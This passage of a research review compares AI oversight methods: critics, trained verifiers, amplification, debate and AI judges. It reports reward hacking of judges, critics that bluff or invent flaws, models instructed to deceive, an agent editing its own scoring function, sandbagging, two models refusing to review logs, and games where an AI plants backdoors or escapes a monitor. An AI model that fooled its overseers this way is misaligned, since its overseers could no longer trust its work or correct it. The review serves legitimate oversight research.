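2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and casts its eight votes on the solver's final answer.
4. The solver's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
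5. The training algorithm updates the model on both roles. The judge never changes.

On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

In the baseline run, which had no critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One solution from late in that run shows what the judge came to accept. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order, at various times of day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch. The task is to find how many different orders the secretary might type the remaining letters in after lunch.

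The solver assumed that letter 9 always came next, which left 2⁷ = 128 possibilities for the other seven letters. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive while she is partway through the older ones, so the correct count is 704. The solver padded its argument with comments such as "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, was not taking part. The judge repeated the reasoning and approved it.

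With a critic, the judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

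The estimate that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap is quite uncertain, because the upper reference comes from a single run. If the reference's true peak were 75.85%, the same 2.11-point gain would close 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They think it matters more that accuracy did not fall after its peak. This seems right, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop the baseline run.

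Debate was slower, however, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also tried two remedies that needed no critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking than in a matched baseline, and making the solver write numbered steps lowered the peak and worsened the later decline.

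### What the critic learned

Some of the critic's objections were the kind that debate was designed to produce. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower limit. The critic pointed out that at this limit the solver's equation has only one real root, but the solution needs three positive roots. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer.

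Other objections were bluffs. When the solver correctly answered a question about geometric sequences, the critic attacked its handling of a special case, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the complaint. The critic also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The critic had instructions to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. This follows from the reward, since a critic gets nothing for persuading the judge that a correct solution is correct.

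Kenton and colleagues accept this in principle. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, true or not, and they care only whether the solver improves. But they had hoped the critic would argue better than it did. It used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Theorists had also worried that debaters might forget how to expose lies once lying became rare, which would let lying return. The researchers looked for such cycles by matching solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. Each then seemed to level off, with no clear sign of cycling.

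### Keeping the two sides in balance

The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Moving second also helped the critic, because it could fit its attack to a finished solution, while the solver had to prepare for any attack.

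Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, a critic trained in this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it. Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 gave similar results, although at 150 the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A word limit also blocks some useful criticism. Fifty words are enough to say that the table in the water report compares old plants with new ones, but probably too few to explain to an official why a statistical model doesn't suit the data.

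To test whether the critic could have done better, the researchers also kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

The critic can therefore often identify the right verdict but fail to convince the judge. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may rarely change its initial verdict. The task is also harder than ordinary debate, because the critic has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. A critic with more knowledge may add little if the judge can't use that knowledge.

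### Weaker judges and misleading players

A rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the standard judge. To test whether a rebuttal would help a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This weaker judge did best with a critique and a rebuttal, worse with only a critique, and worst with neither. With both, the solver's accuracy was close to the level it had reached with the standard judge and one critique.

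Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts of fixed models, but they did not study training. The result above suggests that rebuttals can matter in training, at least when the judge depends heavily on the debaters. The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal.

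In another test, the researchers told the solver to deceive the judge with a wrong answer. Early in training it complied, but sometimes clumsily revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The solver still reached about the same peak, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them.

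This result is weak evidence about misaligned models. The solver also learned to ignore its instructions when there was no critic, so much of the effect came from reinforcement learning itself. A model that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt, but Kenton and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They also assume that the two players start out willing to compete. If both were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge.

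### A critic that rejects everything

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a more worrying result. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset and criticised the solutions. The judge was either a much smaller Llama model or another copy of the Qwen model. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the solver replied and the critic spoke again.

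With the small judge, the solver's accuracy was between that of a consultancy baseline and that of a model trained on the true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. But in the longer debates, both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the solver in its first turn and then declared the solution incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

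The solver kept improving while the judge got worse, probably in part because the training algorithm compares each reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and that half the attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.06, so a correct solution earns 0.04 more than average and a wrong one 0.04 less. The differences would be the same if the judge accepted 90% and 82%. A harsh judge can therefore still train the solver, but the solver learns nothing if the judge rejects everything.

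Wells and colleagues see their results as early signs of promise, but they trained each version only once and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The consultancy model also kept improving, so the experiment could not show that debate prevents the kind of collapse that Kenton and colleagues saw. They suggest restraining the critic by penalising it when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or by having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether such changes would solve the problem or lead to subtler tricks.

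Prover-estimator debate is a protocol designed to have better incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou nevertheless describe misaligned incentives in models trained on it, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Does the critic need training at all?

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested, without training any model, whether a critic that only follows a prompt would be enough. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers then imitated training by selecting each side's best outputs.

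Suppose a pool holds *N* solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to *N* for the highest. Selecting the best of *n* random draws picks the solution at rank *i* with probability

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has an 18% chance of selection after ten draws, compared with 2% after one. Reversing the ranking in the same formula makes selection most likely for the critiques that lower the judge's score most. Researchers can therefore strengthen the solver and the critic separately, which is hard to do in real training.

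The experiment covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even as the judge approved more solutions. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped with programming and grid puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs. Selecting the strongest rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

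In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers separated two benefits of having many critiques. Averaging the judge's score over them helped a lot, while picking the harshest one helped only on the programming problems with rebuttals. Most of the benefit therefore came from reducing noise in the score, and little came from competition.

Stronger critiques did help on some programming questions, usually when the critic found an input on which the program failed. In one example, a program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. After an ordinary critique, the judge gave the faulty program a 59% chance of being right. The judge lowered this to zero after the strongest critique, which argued that the program gives 6 instead of 4 for a network with a centre and two end points.

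Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, and the program is wrong. But the critique that best convinced the judge led to the right verdict through a false calculation. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first end point and then four more on average to reach the other. Rewarding a critic only for convincing the judge does nothing to correct such an error.

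This method may also miss what makes a trained critic necessary. It selects among answers to one question at a time, so no model can learn a trick that works on every question, whereas real training rewards such tricks. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward from an AI judge carried over to new problems much better than the reward based on the correct answers. They suspect that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

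That finding suggests caution about the more optimistic claim in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). The study improved debaters' prompts through repeated tournaments. Prompts selected for persuasion had a smaller gap in performance between training and test questions than prompts selected for helping the judge find the truth, and did at least as well on the test questions. Reedi and colleagues take this as evidence of more transferable reasoning. But persuasive tricks can transfer too, so a small gap doesn't by itself show that the reasoning improved.

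### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wells and colleagues mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the stronger judge could already judge them almost perfectly. If 90% of solutions are correct, an honest critic facing an accurate judge can win only 10% of the reward, and must invent objections to win more. But most solutions were correct in the Kenton experiment too, and the critic also learned to bluff there, so an easy task strengthens the incentive to bluff but is not its only source.

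The Qwen debaters were also limited to 768 tokens for each stretch of reasoning or argument, which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to weaken a model for which the task was too easy. A critic that cannot work through a problem has to rely more on rhetoric. In the Kenton experiment, the critic could reason privately at any length but had to keep its critique under 150 words, whereas 768 tokens allows for about 500 words.

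Length seems the most convincing explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure in their own runs when they removed the word limit. Speaking last cannot explain the failure by itself, since their critic also spoke last in the main experiment. The judge's size and quality probably matter too. The small Llama judge failed faster than the Qwen judge, and the weakened Gemini judge was easier to persuade than the standard one. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

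The disagreement over training the critic is harder to settle. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues found a fixed critic sufficient. Both could be right if a solver needs many training steps to learn how to get past a fixed critic, because selecting the best of ten or twenty attempts would not reveal that. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that they may have put too little pressure on the solver. The obvious next test is a full training run that compares fixed and learning critics with the same judge and word limit.

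### From mathematics to fuzzy tasks

The three 2026 experiments described at length here all used problems with definite answers. The judge in the Kenton experiment could solve two thirds of them itself, so it could often check a critic's claim by doing the calculation. An official reading a report on drinking water can't calculate whether the city should act. Fuzzy tasks like this also give the critic far more ambiguities to complain about, and the judge may find those complaints harder to dismiss.

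Math tasks may understate debate's value in one respect, because a solution with a real flaw in its reasoning could still have the right final answer. If the task were to produce a sound argument, one confirmed flaw might be enough to reject it.

The researchers did not use the answer key in training, but it helped them design the training because they could see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and held up with one. A developer training a model to write policy reports would also notice if a critic won nearly every debate, but could not easily tell whether the reports were bad or the critic was merely persuasive. She could reuse the limits that worked in mathematics, but she would not know whether they suit longer and vaguer disputes. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models on fuzzy tasks and using a more powerful model to measure the results. This would reveal a collapse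 in accuracy unless the more powerful model fell for the same arguments.

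## How do the methods compare on assumptions, cost and results?

Each of the four methods leaves the overseer with a different job, and researchers have mostly tested them on different tasks.

| Method | What must be true | What the human still judges | Model calls per verdict | Best evidence so far | Tasks tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | The critic finds the flaws that matter, and the judge can confirm them | Whether each objection is real, and whether to accept the answer | Usually one critique; CriticGPT's search sampled 28 | Labellers found 45% of hidden flaws with a critic, 27% without | Summaries, code, exam questions | Invented flaws; false confidence after a clean review |
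| Trained verifiers | New answers resemble the labelled ones, and the labels are right | A sample of training examples, and unclear cases | One score; 64 checks for the hardest proofs | A system built around a verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam | Mostly mathematics | The policy exploits scoring errors; sound steps that prove too little |
| Amplification | Good answers to the parts give a good answer to the whole, and errors don't build up | How to split the task, and how to combine the replies | At least one per part, possibly thousands; one after distillation | A million-move puzzle solved without error, from a plan that people wrote | Puzzles, film reviews, novels | Lost context; errors that all the assistants share |
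| Debate | Lies are harder to defend than to expose, and the judge can follow the dispute | Who is right on the disputed point | One critique and at least one vote; more with rebuttals | Training with a critic prevented a collapse in accuracy and recovered 45% of the performance gap | Hidden texts, mathematics, code, grid puzzles | Obfuscated arguments; critics that bluff |

The evidence column doesn't rank the methods, because every entry uses a different task and a different measure of success.

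The table also doesn't show when people do the work. Experts label a verifier's training examples once, but someone has to read a critic's objections to every answer. A verifier therefore makes the most sense for checking thousands of similar answers, and a critic for checking a few unusual ones.

### What a verdict costs

The number of calls is a poor measure of compute, because one call can be very long. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a single critique used 58,173 tokens, nearly all of them private reasoning, to produce 255 characters of text. When the researchers capped critiques at a small fraction of the full token budget, the critic ran out of tokens and gave no verdict. They eventually gave judges the full budget too.

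A method that makes more calls can also cost less. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) compared judges on 200 records from Hard2Verify, a benchmark for checking solutions to hard mathematics problems. One verdict from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.396. A jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b cost $0.033 if it only pooled its opinions and $0.062 if it deliberated. The jury was more accurate than Opus in both cases. Deliberation takes longer, which matters if a person is waiting.

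Counting calls leaves out the computation used for training. *VERDICT* (2026) estimates that training a critic for one subject takes roughly 100–1,000 GPU-hours. Its own method needs no training but uses 3.8 times as much computation per answer, and the paper argues that this requires less computation overall for anyone who works across many subjects. That seems right for occasional use. But 500 GPU-hours spread over a million verdicts is less than two GPU-seconds each, so a laboratory that trains on one kind of task would probably prefer the specialised critic.

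In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, scoring a solution without a critic took nine calls (one to write it and eight to vote on it), and using a critic added only one more. Training the critic took more compute, because it used half of every batch.

A fair comparison also measures each method against other uses of the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) did this with small models. Below 7 billion parameters, taking the most common of several answers worked better than asking the model to judge them, and at 7 billion the results were too close to tell which was better. Other researchers had found that a trained verifier beat majority voting at about that size, so a verifier seems to need training to justify the tokens it uses. Debate trailed repeated sampling by the smallest margin, but in this version three models discussed a question and then voted,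 with no judge.

For stronger systems, looking for specific errors may be a better use of tokens than collecting more judgements. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits a solution into parts, then has one model propose errors and another check each proposal. At every budget shown, up to 128,000 tokens per solution, this did at least as well as taking a vote of up to 64 judgements. The method combines amplification, criticism and verification, so its results aren't evidence for any one of them over the others.

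### Measuring what a protocol rewards

Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a method meant to make models honest. They run each protocol twice per question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. The agent score difference is

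ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability she gives the false answer when the agent argues for that. If she believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A positive difference means that an agent trained to be believed would earn more by telling the truth.

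Their best argument for the measure is their OpenTrust protocol, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more than 90% of a sample of their questions correctly, so the judge would be highly accurate under OpenTrust without providing any oversight. The protocol's agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge believes the agent whether its answer is right or wrong. The measure also removes the need to decide how often a consultant should lie, which earlier comparisons of debate with consultancy depended on. It can also be applied to an unaided judge who hasn't seen a hidden text, since that judge rewards the agent for agreeing with what she already believed.

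A judge who believes truthful agents 4% of the time and liars 3% of the time also scores 0.29 on this measure, though her verdicts would be useless for deciding whether to accept an answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that an average can hide rare failures, and suggest also looking at the worst cases.

They tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some agents had a calculator, but the judge did not. They reported the results using a version of the measure based on squared errors, which ranges from −2 to 2.

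| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly above the unaided judge. This version of the score equals 4*p* − 2 for a judge alone and for a debate in which both sides speak at once, where *p* is the average probability the judge gives to the true answer. So *p* was about 81% for the judge alone and 85% after a debate. This is more a demonstration of the measure than a test of debate, because the questions were easy and there was only one judge model.

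Consultancy's low score is more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The consultants were also instructed differently from the agents that gave a single argument, which may explain part of the drop. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from letting a judge ask questions. The result is still worth following up because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

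### When the advisers can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative protocol on expert-level multiple-choice questions. It used 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the claim their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the verdict.

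| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| For reference: always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

The debates gave these judges almost no help in telling which model was right. Scores were much higher with debate than for the unaided judge, but the unaided judge had to choose among all the options. Debate narrowed the choice to two, so tossing a coin between the debaters would have scored 50%.

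Disagreement resolution did better, but it left the judge little to decide. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the remaining errors were therefore wrong answers that the models agreed on and the judge accepted. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that a dishonest one would threaten both protocols. Under that assumption, their method is a good way to get better answers, but it offers little protection when the models agree on a wrong answer, which is when an overseer needs a judge.

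The ranking also changed with the judge and the models. With one pair of advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by about three points for stronger ones. Two separate consultants beat debate in this experiment, almost matched it in the reading experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, and did worse in the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues. The results vary too much to support a general ranking, even of these closely related protocols.

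### Rating the overseer and the overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* asks how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. The researchers treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives a separate rating for each. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

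1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ᵍ)/400)),

where *E*ₕ is Houdini's rating and *E*ᵍ is the Guard's. A player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven.

The researchers then plot these ratings against each model's general ability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model has mastered the game. They use the fitted lines to estimate a success rate for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the starting Guard's.

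| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, although it seems far ahead of the other games and Elasky and colleagues cite it as the highest. A judge who picks sides at random wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

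These estimates already assume that oversight is stacked in levels. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, up to the target, and oversight must succeed at every level. As an invented example, suppose the target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. With one level, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. With two levels, each game is even, and the chance of winning both is 25%. With four, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each game and has a 76% chance of winning it, so the chance of winning all four is 33%. With ten, its chance in each game rises to 86%, but the chance of winning all ten falls to 23%.

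Stacking therefore helps up to a point, provided the game favours the Guard when the two players are equally capable. If it favours Houdini, extra levels only add chances to fail, and one level is best. How fast each player's rating rises with ability also matters. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's rating rose faster than the Guard's because more capable models produced working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to detect.

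The calculation makes oversight look more orderly than it is likely to be. It treats the levels as independent, but a flaw that one Guard misses could carry over to the next level. It also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it, although spotting one planted fault doesn't make the model that planted it safe to rely on. The tested models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines.

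The games are rough stand-ins for supervision. The models misbehaved because they were prompted to. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and a real attack could spread across several files. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and it put the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the games. The method for combining ratings could be useful with more realistic tests, but the percentages shouldn't be used as estimates of real risk. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic task, spotting deliberate sabotage in research code. It found that debate improved little or not at all on a single judge. Splitting the investigation among many agents raised AUROC (the chance of ranking a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one) by about 0.09,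 which was within noise.

### Choosing a method by task

None of these comparisons includes all four methods, so a developer choosing among them has to start from the kind of task.

If a program can check the result, as Lean can check a proof, that check should decide whether the result is correct. A trained verifier or a critic can still help the policy find a proof, but its assessment adds nothing once Lean has accepted the proof. People should spend their time checking that the formal statement matches what they meant.

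Many tasks have no such program, but a competent judge can confirm a flaw once someone points it out. The evidence is strongest for critics on these tasks, and a single critique is a sensible default. Elasky and colleagues recommend first checking that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge tests the critic's objections. Both checks require a sample of problems with known answers.

Policy research contains many flaws of this kind, and critics have become very good at finding them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors AI systems could find in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best system found 99% of errors in papers that contained one each. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year, so any ranking by cost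 will soon be out of date. These figures cover only the kinds of error that the researchers classified, and the researchers measured false alarms on an earlier model. Still, a current system would have a good chance of flagging the table on page 41 of the water report.

For training a policy on such tasks, rather than checking one answer, debate has the most direct evidence of resisting reward hacking, but only on mathematics and with limits on the critic. The experiments give conflicting results on whether the critic needs training, so it would be premature to rank debate above a fixed critic.

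Amplification suits tasks whose parts someone can check separately, such as the moves of a puzzle or the costs in a budget. For a long report or a large program, a developer should still have the whole reviewed, since the parts can lose context, as they did with novels and film reviews. There isn't enough evidence to say whether splitting such a task works better than asking for several critiques of the complete answer.

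No method has done well enough on fuzzy tasks to be recommended as the final check. It is more practical to separate out the parts people can confirm, such as whether the water report compares like with like, and leave the final decision to people. To rank the methods on these tasks, researchers would need questions whose answers become known later, and would have to compare every method using the same judge and the same budget.

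## How does an auditor that is itself a trained model fail?

All four methods have a trained model do some of the checking, whether it writes the critique, scores the proof, answers a subquestion or judges the debate. Suppose such an auditor approves the sixty-page water report, including the faulty table on page 41. It may be unable to work out that the comparison between old and new plants is unfair. It may give too much credit to long, confident reports. It may have learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the report. Or its training may have rewarded audits that looked thorough to a grader who didn't check the reports themselves.

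The official sees the same approval in each case, but the remedies differ. A more capable auditor addresses a lack of ability, but not a misconception that more capable models share. A second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Auditors that can't do the work

An auditor's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it will judge a particular kind of work. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested AI judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the better answer 46% of the time, worse than chance. A Qwen3 model about twenty times larger scored 68%, and the best judge, GLM-5.1, scored 90%. But on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 78% and the larger one 77%. No judge scored highest on all four datasets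 in the study.

Some judges make mistakes even with the correct answer in front of them. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The top judges were right 92–97% of the time in mathematics, but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Phi-4 gave the most accurate verdicts overall but came ninth at rating the quality of conversations. A developer therefore has to test an auditor on the kind of work it will check.

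In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on logs of AI agents that human reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already labelled. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one case they caught, an agent had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

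These rates are good, but misbehaviour is rare in most real logs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 80 of them, miss 20 and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one in seven flags would be correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not yet suitable where people need to catch nearly every case.

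### Length, position and tone

A capable auditor can still respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers on LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time. The most recent MiniMax judge, which is far more accurate, still did so 14.7% of the time. The researchers also padded answers with harmless, generic text to measure bias towards length, which was 0.55 for the small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. More accurate judges were less biased, but all of them showed some bias.

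Position bias is easy to deal with, because a developer can have the judge compare the answers in both orders and set aside any verdict that changes. Length bias is harder to deal with, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Most of the evidence on confident tone comes from the training runs described earlier, in which judges rewarded assertive solutions and harsh critiques.

AI judges can also be systematically harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on seven sets of graded criteria. On one set, used to grade essays by English learners, the human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of the first five AI judging setups put more than 4.2% there. A constant bias like this does little harm when the judge only has to pick the better of two essays, but it matters a lot when essays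 need a certain score to pass.

### How quickly a policy finds the judge's errors

Training a policy against a judge makes the judge's biases more dangerous because the policy gets thousands of chances to find them. In their 2026 paper on debate training, Kenton and colleagues wrote that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this view, the problem depends on the gap in ability between the two rather than on the judge's ability alone.

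Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, an October study, tried to separate these explanations. Two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Their reward came from a fixed judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured each judge's initial ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a wrong one. The fooled fraction is

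(*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀),

where *F*₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts at the start of training and *F* is the share it accepts later. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a fooled fraction of 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The table shows the results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Policy size | Judge size | Judge's initial AUC | Training steps until 30% fooled | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 |
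|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 14 | 98% |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.84 | 17 | 82% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 0.89 | 49 | 37% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 17 | 97% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.81 | 23 | 65% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 0.87 | 45 | 41% |

The most informative comparison is between the second row and the last. The 3-billion judge had a bigger lead over its policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7-billion judge had over its own. Yet its policy fooled it to the 30% level in 17 steps, against 45 for the other pair, and to the 50% level 3.5 times sooner. If the gap determined how quickly a judge is fooled, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the 7-billion judge.

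This is evidence against the gap explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, better judges, as measured by AUC, tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). Wang could not formally separate the two explanations for the pace. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one combination, so the study hardly tests the case that worried Kenton and colleagues. Size doesn't reliably predict a judge's resistance either, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three different families ended up between 37% and 85% fooled.

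No policy trained on a judge's rewards became detectably more accurate on new problems, and the weakest judges made accuracy much worse. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and to 2% with a judge from another model family. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so the judge was the reason that policy had not improved. The smaller policy made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

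The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted even simple errors from the policies. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

### Why a second auditor may not help

The natural response to an unreliable auditor is to add another. If each one misses a share *p* of faults, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the same fault is

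*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Two auditors that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both miss 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 9%, so adding the second auditor only reduces missed faults from 10% to about 9%.

Researchers often express the same loss as a number of independent votes. A jury of *K* auditors with an average correlation of ρ is worth

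*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three studies from 2026 give an idea of how large the correlations are. Yang and colleagues formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten judges with openly available weights. For these two larger juries, the correlations in the table are worked out from the reported number of independent votes.

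| Jury | Correlation of errors | Chance that two members miss the same fault, if each misses 10% | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
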